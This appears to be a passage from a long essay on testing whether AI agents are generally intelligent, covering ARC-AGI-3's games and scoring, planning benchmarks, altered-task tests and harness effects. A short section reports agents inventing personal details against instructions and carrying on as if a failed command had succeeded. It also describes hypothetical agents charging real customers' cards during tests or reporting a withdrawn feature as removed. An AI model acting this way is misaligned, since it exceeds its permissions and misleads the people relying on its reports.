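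The paper also claims that current reasoning models can automate any domain in which they have enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Much of software meets both conditions, so on this view we should expect models to succeed at long programming projects without general intelligence. The paper's further claim that human reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge in this way is too strong, since few people reason well about tax law before studying it. But most people can make some progress in a small, unfamiliar world with simple rules, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of such worlds.

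### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. It published 25 as a demonstration and keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what any of the keys do.

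Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far. A player might discover on the first level that a key rotates a shape, and a few levels later have to plan a series of rotations and pushes. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and collide, or that a shape has an inside and an outside. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go".

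They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical check, they consider two games probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Taken literally, this check can catch only games with practically the same solution. Suppose each game has a 200-line solution, for a total of 400 lines. The games would fail the check if a 200-line program solved both, but they would pass if the shared program had 210 lines, even though nearly all of its code serves both games. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to the harder game, which is at least half of the total.

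It also compares the solutions to games, not the methods used to discover them. A model that had practised on thousands of small grid games could learn to press every key once, click on anything that stands out and watch what changes. That routine would help in nearly all 135 games, but it wouldn't appear in any of the solutions.

Further checks rule out luck on levels after the tutorial. Programs played the games at random for up to a million steps and could not beat any of these levels. ARC Prize wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but it allows easier tutorials, and random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

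A search that learns as it goes can do much better than random play. StochasticGoose, which won ARC Prize's preview competition in the summer of 2025, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could. The final benchmark has different games, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the preview's, but a score of around 10% doesn't seem to require much understanding.

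Finally, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and had them try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, with no instructions and a 30-minute limit. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level.

### Scoring a level

The score is based on *action efficiency*, which is how few actions in an environment a system needs, compared with people, to solve it on first contact. If people typically need h actions for a level and the agent takes a, then

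level score = (h ÷ a)²

with the ratio h ÷ a capped at 1.15. Squaring makes inefficiency expensive. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, and any level the agent didn't complete scores zero. A separate cap prevents very efficient play on a few levels from making up for uncompleted ones.

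A real example comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, got no further, and scored 2.04% for the game. ka59 has seven levels, whose weights add up to 28, so the first level is worth 1/28 of the total. The reported score implies that the human baseline for that level was also 28, this time in actions:

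(28 ÷ 37)² ≈ 57% for the level, and 57% ÷ 28 ≈ 2.04% for the game

ARC Prize has changed its human baseline since launch. The Decoder reported in March that agents were compared with the second-best of ten first-time players and got no credit for beating that person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation switched to the median player. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make it impossible to match the lowest action count, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. The foundation also raised the cap on level scores to 1.15 so that one poor level wouldn't pull an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

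"Median player" means the median among those who completed the level. Only two of the fourteen people who tried the game bp35 finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. *VISTA* (2026), which tests agents on several sets of games, notes that another benchmark, AI GameStore, uses the median score among everyone who played. That is an easier standard to meet when many people fail.

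### How people can score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Four months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official logs that the average human tester had scored 48%.

Both human figures can be right because they measure different things. The 100% means that each game was solved by at least one person. Similarly, every question on an exam could be answered correctly by at least two pupils even if the average mark was 48%.

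OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but ARC Prize's own data make the estimate plausible. In its table for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, compared with two of the twelve who tried sp80. People who stop partway get credit for the levels they completed, which raises the average, but squaring lowers it because about half of those who complete a level need more actions than the median.

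momom2, a commenter on LessWrong, calls the comparison between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", and argues that the scoring guarantees high human scores while punishing anything below them. The first complaint is fair. ARC Prize selected games that at least two people could solve, then compared the success of a whole panel with the average performance of a single model. But a fairer comparison in March would have been roughly 48% against 0.5%, which is still a gap of about a hundredfold. momom2 also expected the score to be close to a yes-or-no verdict on whether an AI matches the best people. Later models have scored 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7%, so in practice it has been more informative than that.

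### Winning a level on a false theory

A score doesn't show why an agent won. To find out, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the private games. For each public game, it wrote a correct strategy, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings.

Opus's success on ka59 was a coincidence. It wrongly believed that clicking teleported the character it was controlling, but the first level was forgiving enough that acting on this belief worked. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus, now more confident in its theory, decided that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

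In another game, ar25, Opus worked out within four actions that the controls moved things in mirror image, and completed the first level with a correct theory. It then invented rules about punching holes and also failed the second level. Its score for the whole game was 0.15%, which works out to only about 5% for the first level, because the weights of ar25's eight levels add up to 36. It had scored 57% on the level of ka59 that it misunderstood. The action-efficiency score was therefore about ten times higher for the lucky win than for the one based on understanding. This matters less over a whole game, because a false theory is unlikely to keep working for six or seven levels and the early levels carry little weight.

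In the most common failure, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In a game about dipping a container in paint, Opus had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth action and the key that dipped it by its sixth, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

The models' knowledge of old games also made them worse at new ones. Both models kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, which is about combining keys, for the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. We usually worry about the opposite effect, where training coverage makes a model look more capable than it is.

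These findings depend on what the models wrote about their own play, which may not reflect how they chose their moves. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning under the normal settings, so ARC Prize had to run it in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself. People may also win levels on false theories, but their replays wouldn't show this because they record only moves.

On a much longer job, an agent may likewise get the first part of a booking system working because of a wrong guess about how the firm sets its prices, and that part will pass every test. To find out whether the agent understood the pricing, an evaluator has to give it a case in which the wrong guess leads to a different answer from the firm's actual pricing.

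### From under 1% to 62.7%

Scores on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for commercial models rose quickly during 2026. All the figures below come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at launch, in March) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
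| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto extended the line on the chart after Sol scored 7.8% and joked that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. He also wrote that people reliably score more than 90%, but this is hard to reconcile with the public games, where most attempts ended before the last level.

In September, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting on this harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so on those levels Astra was more efficient than the typical player who finished. ARC Prize had expected people to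 remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

On the Standard harness, too, Astra probably did better than the average tester. It scored 62.7% on the private games, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier.

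### What Astra's result supports

The result is strong evidence against the sceptical view that language models can only recombine what they have read and can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. A system with those limits should do badly on secret games with no instructions, as the March models did. An investor who cites Astra's score therefore has stronger evidence than one who cites a recruiting job or a trip to Lisbon.

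Training on lookalike games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize released three games in July 2025 and another 22 by March 2026, so developers have had examples of the format and could have invented thousands more. The foundation tries to guard against this by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones, but it can't inspect companies' training data. Chollet said in the Fast Company interview that he expected developers to use the same tactic on ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive.

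A large gap between a model's public and private scores might mean that it memorised the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, but the public games are easier, so this gap doesn't prove memorisation. A small gap wouldn't rule out practice on similar games, which could raise both scores equally.

Astra's notes offer some evidence of real adaptation. It invented a shorthand for each game, and one entry recorded that it should extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. This looks much more like planning with learned rules than trial and error. But the examples ARC Prize quotes come from the public games s5i5 and wa30, so Astra may have seen them in training. Similar notes from private games would be better evidence, although publishing them would reveal the games.

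If Astra did practise on lookalikes, it would still have acquired a real skill, because it solved games it had never seen and had to discover their rules. But the skill might be limited to small grid games. In Chollet's terms, practice raises the system's priors, so the same score would indicate less intelligence. How much less depends on training data that only OpenAI can examine.

The games are also simpler than most work in ways unrelated to training. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful observation can establish a rule. They are also closed-ended, with a fixed goal and a new level that appears when the player reaches it. The rental firm's customers behave differently from day to day, and nothing signals when the booking system is good enough. ARC Prize cites the closed, deterministic mechanics when it explains why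 it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. METR's longest tasks take people many hours, but they are software jobs of a fairly familiar kind. Passing both tests would show that a system can handle unfamiliar rules for a few minutes and familiar work for a day, but it might still be unable to do unfamiliar work for a day. This is because a wrong idea about an unfamiliar world does more damage the longer the agent builds on it, as happened with Opus by the second level of ka59.

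Action efficiency doesn't measure what an agent does between actions, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves in its reasoning and only the one it makes will count. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. People can think between moves too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does mean that Astra learned from less experience than people needed, not necessarily with less effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is accurate for actions but not for cost.

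### Chollet's forecast

According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet responded to Astra's score by bringing forward his forecast for AGI, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen.

He had more or less committed himself to this in the spring. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he said any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards AGI. He deserves credit for not explaining the improvement away when it came, particularly since critics often accuse him of replacing each test as soon as machines pass it.

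But his two predictions from the spring are in tension. If he expected companies to raise their scores by practising on guessed tasks, a rapid rise could be a sign of that practice rather than of progress towards AGI. He may think that the private games are different enough to make such practice ineffective, or that Astra improved too quickly for practice to explain it. Either could be true, but we can't tell from the scores alone. His new forecast is worth taking seriously because he is a well-informed critic who has moved against his own earlier position, but it isn't additional evidence beyond the score that prompted it.

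### Games released after training

A cheaper way to test a model in an unfamiliar environment is to use a commercial game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. OpenAI gives the example of *Slay the Spire 2*, in which players build a deck of cards as they fight a series of monsters. Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating one of the game's daily challenges, though the game came out after Sol's cutoff.

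The challenge was randomized, so Sol couldn't have memorized a winning sequence of moves. Training coverage could still be high, because the game is a sequel. Players had spent years writing guides to the first *Slay the Spire*, which Sol had also beaten, and much of their advice on building a deck should apply to the second. Each card's effect is also written on it in plain English, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what every key does.

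One success also doesn't show how many other challenges the model failed. An agent that can search the web may find a guide to a game that is missing from its training data. Even without web access, a cutoff date is only as reliable as the developer's account of what went into later rounds of training.

These are reasons to look at what is new about a game rather than when it came out. A sequel released last week may require nothing that the original didn't. A player who knows every published strategy for an old game can still lose if someone has secretly changed its rules.

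## Altering a familiar task to tell planning from routine

Changing a familiar task is an old way to test whether behaviour has a purpose. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it. He keeps the same goal but changes how he reaches it, which James took as the mark of a mind.

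An animal doesn't need much of a mind to change how it reaches a goal. A frog that meets an upturned jar on its way up for air will swim back down and around the rim, and the physiologist Goltz found that frogs often did so even without their cerebral hemispheres. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and often uses the left if the right is missing. Varying the means is therefore evidence against a fixed routine, but it isn't enough to show general intelligence.

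Altering a familiar task is still a useful check on an agent. The evaluator takes a task the agent does well, changes it so that the usual steps no longer reach the goal, and watches what the agent does next.

### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous animal to fail such a test. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, one wasp did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story widely known, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

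In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its sources and found it much tidier than the observations. Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also described another colony of the same species, whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few tries. A popular biology book later gave both Fabre's result and a contrary one in the same paragraph. The engineer Wooldridge apparently took the story from that book but left out the contrary result in 1963, and his version became the standard one.

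Jane Brockmann published a much more careful test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

These studies matter for testing agents because the verdict depends on how long the test lasts. Wasps of one species changed their behaviour after three or four repetitions, while another species took up to twenty, so an experimenter who stopped after two would have called both automata. A repeated step may also have a purpose. Some wasps use the inspection to turn around inside the burrow, and Brockmann thought that re-entering helped keep prey from getting stuck. Similarly, an agent that rereads a file before every edit may look mechanical, but rereading lets it detect changes made by someone else.

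A wasp can also find a new method. One that nested on a steep slope failed six times to grab her caterpillar fast enough as she turned around. On the seventh try she held it by the middle and braked it with her legs.

### Making a puzzle bigger

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models that could solve small versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, could also solve larger ones. They checked every move with a simulator. The same method solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size, so a person who understood it could in principle solve larger versions too.

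The accuracy of the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of room to reason more. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment. One objection was that the list of moves becomes too long to write. At about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for twelve discs, but not the 8,191 needed for thirteen.

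This can't explain failures with eight discs, where the solution takes 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight discs usually came around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move.

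Later tests also suggest that the output limit was not the main cause of the failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time to keep each answer short, and it still had difficulty at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models never used up a budget of 30,000 tokens on the puzzle.

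Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet Apple had counted models as failing those cases. The revised version drops them. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their finding still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

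Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A simple routine solves this version without much planning. Two pairs cross, and one pair brings the boat back. After 98 round trips, the last two pairs cross together, making 197 crossings in total. No actor leaves their own agent at any point. The model had much more difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the pairs have to split up.

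A larger puzzle may therefore need no more planning than a small one. In the Tower of Hanoi, extra discs mainly test whether a model can carry out a known routine without error. Each disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so accumulated errors cause many of the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time. If its error rate per move stayed the same, it would solve the nine-disc puzzle about 3% of the time (0.182²). Shojaee and colleagues reported that its accuracy collapsed at nine discs.

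Lawsen avoided these slips by asking models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did very well, though the test was too small to give a precise success rate. But the program is standard, and the models had probably seen it many times in training, so writing it shows that they knew the routine, not that they could plan.

### Blocksworld

Blocksworld, a planning problem that AI researchers have used for decades, allows a better test. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and the solver moves one uncovered block at a time to reach a given arrangement. The solver can also follow a routine that works at any size, putting every block on the table and then building the new towers from the bottom up. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Gemini models and found that the models often used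 this routine. Reaching the goal is therefore weak evidence of planning. Finding the shortest solution is usually better evidence, because the solver has to work out which moves it can avoid.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured this with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of their puzzles the solver has to stack certain goal blocks, each from a different tower, and the lowest one already stands on the table. The shortest plan then takes

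2 × (total number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions, because picking up a block and putting it down count separately. If the solver has to put one block on another, and three blocks cover the lower one while one covers the upper one, the shortest plan takes 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA, a classical planner (a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions), reached its limit at about 25. A second planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved no puzzles within its 60-second limit. Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes, so the planner failures that Bohnet and colleagues describe may partly reflect a short time limit.

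These puzzles can also be solved by a routine. No two goal blocks share a tower, so the solver can uncover each one and stack it without choosing between conflicting moves, and the result is automatically the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues broke this routine by putting two goal blocks in each tower. Gemini still solved about 58% of the puzzles, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

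This result is more informative than the 100-block one. When its efficient routine stopped working, the model could still reach the goal, but it used a clumsier method instead of finding the best new one. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Gemini's successful plans on the original puzzles were always optimal. If it solved 58% of those puzzles but only 21% optimally, nearly two thirds of its successful plans were too long, though perhaps by only a few moves.

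### Disguising the words

A model may do well at Blocksworld because its training data describes stacking blocks. To test this, researchers replace every meaningful word with a random string. "Unstack" might become "qv7x" and "table" might become "m2kd", while the rules stay the same. A classical planner performs identically because it doesn't use the words' meanings.

Early language models did very badly on PlanBench, the standard planning test at the time. Its problems had at most five blocks and needed plans of no more than 16 steps, yet the models failed almost completely when the words were disguised. According to Bohnet and colleagues, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2023 that the models retrieved roughly suitable plans instead of working out what each action would change.

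Corrêa and colleagues used much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, elevator control and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and checked every plan with a program. The models had no tools, so they couldn't use planning software.

| System | Solved with ordinary words, of 360 | Solved in disguise, of 360 | Change |
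|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The best language models can now plan without familiar words, although it was reasonable to claim in 2023 that language models couldn't. Familiar words still help the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for much longer on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures.

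The disguise is also imperfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, so it could use what it knew about them. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score. Disguising the tasks lowered the number it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If it had depended on recognising the domains, the drop should have been much larger in the other four. This comparison isn't conclusive, though, because a model may recognise a domain without writing that down.

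Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a problem about changing the links in an abstract graph. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150.

These results are strong evidence against a routine tied to particular words, but weaker evidence against routines in general, because unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding works just as well when the blocks have meaningless names. Matching Scorpion Maidu also doesn't imply general intelligence, since Scorpion Maidu can only do planning tasks. The models' results were also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of the 45 tasks in a domain called Rovers with ordinary words, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu.

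### Changing the task during a run

A larger or disguised puzzle stays the same once the agent has started, so the agent can make one plan and carry it out. To see whether it can abandon a plan, an evaluator has to change something partway through. The table applies this to the bicycle-rental firm's booking system.

| Change during the run | Replanning | Repeating the routine | Wrongful persistence |
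|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object: a colleague renames a column in the customer database | Checks the database and updates the code | Keeps using the old name | Changes the name back and breaks the colleague's program |
| Remove a tool: the test version of the payment service goes down | Works on something else, or builds a stand-in | Sends the same request over and over | Tests the system on real customers' cards |
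| Revise the goal: the firm cancels its loyalty scheme | Removes the scheme and keeps the rest | Builds the scheme as first planned | Leaves the scheme running and reports that it is gone |

Persistence is often good, as when an agent retries a dropped connection or looks for another supplier after the first one refuses. It is wrong when the agent breaks a constraint to get past an obstacle or keeps pursuing a goal that the client has withdrawn. An evaluator who only checks whether the agent reached the original goal would reward good and wrongful persistence alike.

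Wang and colleagues give examples of several of these failures in their study of long tasks. After someone renamed columns in a database, an agent kept using the old names in its queries. Another agent lacked permission to run a command, missed the error message, and carried on as if the command had worked. A web agent told not to invent personal information made up a name and an email address when a form required them. This last case is wrongful persistence, and the form would probably have accepted the invented details.

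These examples come from failed runs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often agents recover. To measure recovery, we need to compare disturbed runs with undisturbed ones. Suppose an agent finishes the booking system in 80% of undisturbed runs and in 35% of runs in which the database changes halfway through. We couldn't blame the whole difference on poor replanning, because the change may have made the job harder for anyone.

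The evaluator can find out by starting fresh runs from the state just after the change. If the agent succeeds in 70% of those, the change accounts for only 10 percentage points of the drop. The other 35 points come from being in the middle of a run, for example from sticking to the old plan or from a long and confusing transcript. Interrupting some runs with a harmless change, such as renaming a column the agent never uses, would show whether interruptions alone lower the success rate.

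Evaluators can easily repeat the River Crossing mistake here by introducing a change that makes the goal impossible. The agent will then look stubborn if it keeps trying and weak if it stops, even though stopping and saying why is the right response. The evaluator must therefore confirm that the goal is still reachable and that the agent can notice the change. Unusual changes are also better evidence than common ones, because an agent may already have a routine for a common change such as a renamed column.

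An agent can also get stuck on the unaltered task. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi together by taking turns. The two copies began to struggle with only four discs. In most trials they made no illegal moves but moved discs back and forth indefinitely without reaching the solution, so a scorer that checked only whether each move was legal would have missed the failure.

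### Measuring goal-directedness

Two research groups have tried to turn the idea of pursuing a goal into a number. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it has a particular goal. A thermostat set to 20°C is a simple example. At each moment it turns the heating on or off, so a guess that ignores its goal gives each choice a probability of 50%. If assuming the goal raises the probability of what it actually does to 99%, the improvement is

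log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.99 bits per decision

out of a possible 1. By this measure the thermostat is almost perfectly goal-directed.

A goal-directedness score from undisturbed runs can't rule out a routine. If nobody interferes, a digger wasp would act the same way whether she was trying to stock her burrow or following a fixed sequence, so a fixed sequence would also score high. The two explanations predict different actions only when someone moves the cricket she is storing.

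Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), ask how fully a model uses abilities it has shown separately. Suppose an agent can find suppliers and compare quotes when asked to do only that. If it is then told to buy stock as cheaply as possible, it could use those abilities to save $1,000 compared with picking a supplier at random. If it accepts an early quote and saves $400, it has achieved 40% of the savings it was capable of. This comparison helps to distinguish an agent that can't do a job from one that can but doesn't, which isn't possible from a success rate alone.

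Neither measure captures breadth. A weak agent that makes full use of its few abilities scores higher on the second measure than a much more capable agent that doesn't. The thermostat does well on both because it keeps the room at 20°C on a cold night, with a window open or with thirty guests inside, and makes full use of its one ability. But it can't take on any other goal, and if the boiler breaks, it keeps calling for heat, much like the filings pressed against the card.

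## Separating the model from its harness and from brute search

A language model can't pursue a long goal without a harness, the software that people write around it. When an agent finishes a week's work, part of the explanation may be the harness, or brute search, in which a scorer rejects a thousand bad attempts before accepting a good one. Neither necessarily helps with the next kind of task, so each is an alternative to general intelligence as an explanation of the agent's success.

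### What a harness controls

Besides supplying memory and tools, a harness can control how a long job is divided and when the model checks its work and tries again. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that splits a request into at most six subtasks and gives them to the model one at a time, along with tools for searching the web, running code and editing files. Each subtask passes on only its answer and its files. When the conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. At the end, it has the model compare the result with the original request and add whatever is missing.

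Zheng and colleagues tested how much this helps by switching off parts of the harness while one model, GLM-5.2, did 104 everyday tasks. The average score, out of 1, was 0.771 with neither subtasks nor a final check, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. They kept memory on throughout because without it the agent ran out of room or lost track of its work and couldn't finish. Memory may have been the most important part, but its effect on the score wasn't measured.

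Changing the model made a bigger difference. With the full harness, five models scored between 0.613 and 0.821. This doesn't necessarily contradict the position paper, which argued that, among comparable models, the harness explains more of the variation than the model does. These five ranged from one with 9 billion parameters to some of the largest available, and Zheng and colleagues switched off only two parts of one harness.

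How much an aid helps also depends on the model using it. Anthropic reports that letting its models keep notes in files while playing *Slay the Spire* improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. When model and harness interact like this, there may be no single way to divide credit for a success between them, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width, but we can still ask what happens when only one of them changes.

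### Two settings and a tripled score

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

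OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarising a long history instead of deleting the start of it. With the same underlying model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, and it had an interest in the result. But ARC Prize made a similar comparison in September, with GPT-6 Astra on the private games, and found an even larger effect. It compared the Standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, with its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

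| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score on each harness, though these come from different effort levels. More reasoning helped a lot on the Standard harness (apart from an odd drop between "none" and "low") and hardly at all on the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to reconstruct the game on every turn needs to reason much more each time than one that remembers it. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

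The 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none is the most surprising figure in the table. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement over 35.2% probably came from keeping more of the conversation. This is a guess, because ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. The result also means Astra could win unfamiliar games without reasoning for long before each move. Either an ability to pick up rules quickly or practice on similar games could explain that.

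### Which harness gives the right answer

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. The harness provides all the information the games require, and deciding what to write down is part of the test. A shared minimal interface also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. Another advantage, which ARC Prize doesn't mention, is that it can read a model's notes but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

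OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and that its products let them do so. A harness that discards this reasoning therefore measures the effect of discarding it. The human baseline supports OpenAI here, because ARC Prize's testers had no notepad but kept their memories from one move to the next.

Giving every model the same interface is also less neutral than it sounds. If one company trains its models to write notes and another trains them to rely on retained reasoning, the Standard harness favours the first company's models. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, which is sensible because they measure different things. Peng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between evaluations that test whether a complete system succeeds under realistic conditions and evaluations meant to explain why.

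OpenAI has the better argument when the claim is that an agent is generally intelligent. Keeping reasoning and summarising a long history work the same way in any task, and neither gives the model any information about the games. Only the Standard result is direct evidence for the narrower claim that the model can manage its own memory, and 62.7% is still a good score. One model's score on the Provider Adapter is not comparable with another's on the Standard harness.

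Failures need the same care. Sol's 13.3% understated how well it could learn a game by a factor of almost three. Lost reasoning, rather than poor understanding, may also explain some of the mistakes in the replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, such as finding out what a key did and then not using it.

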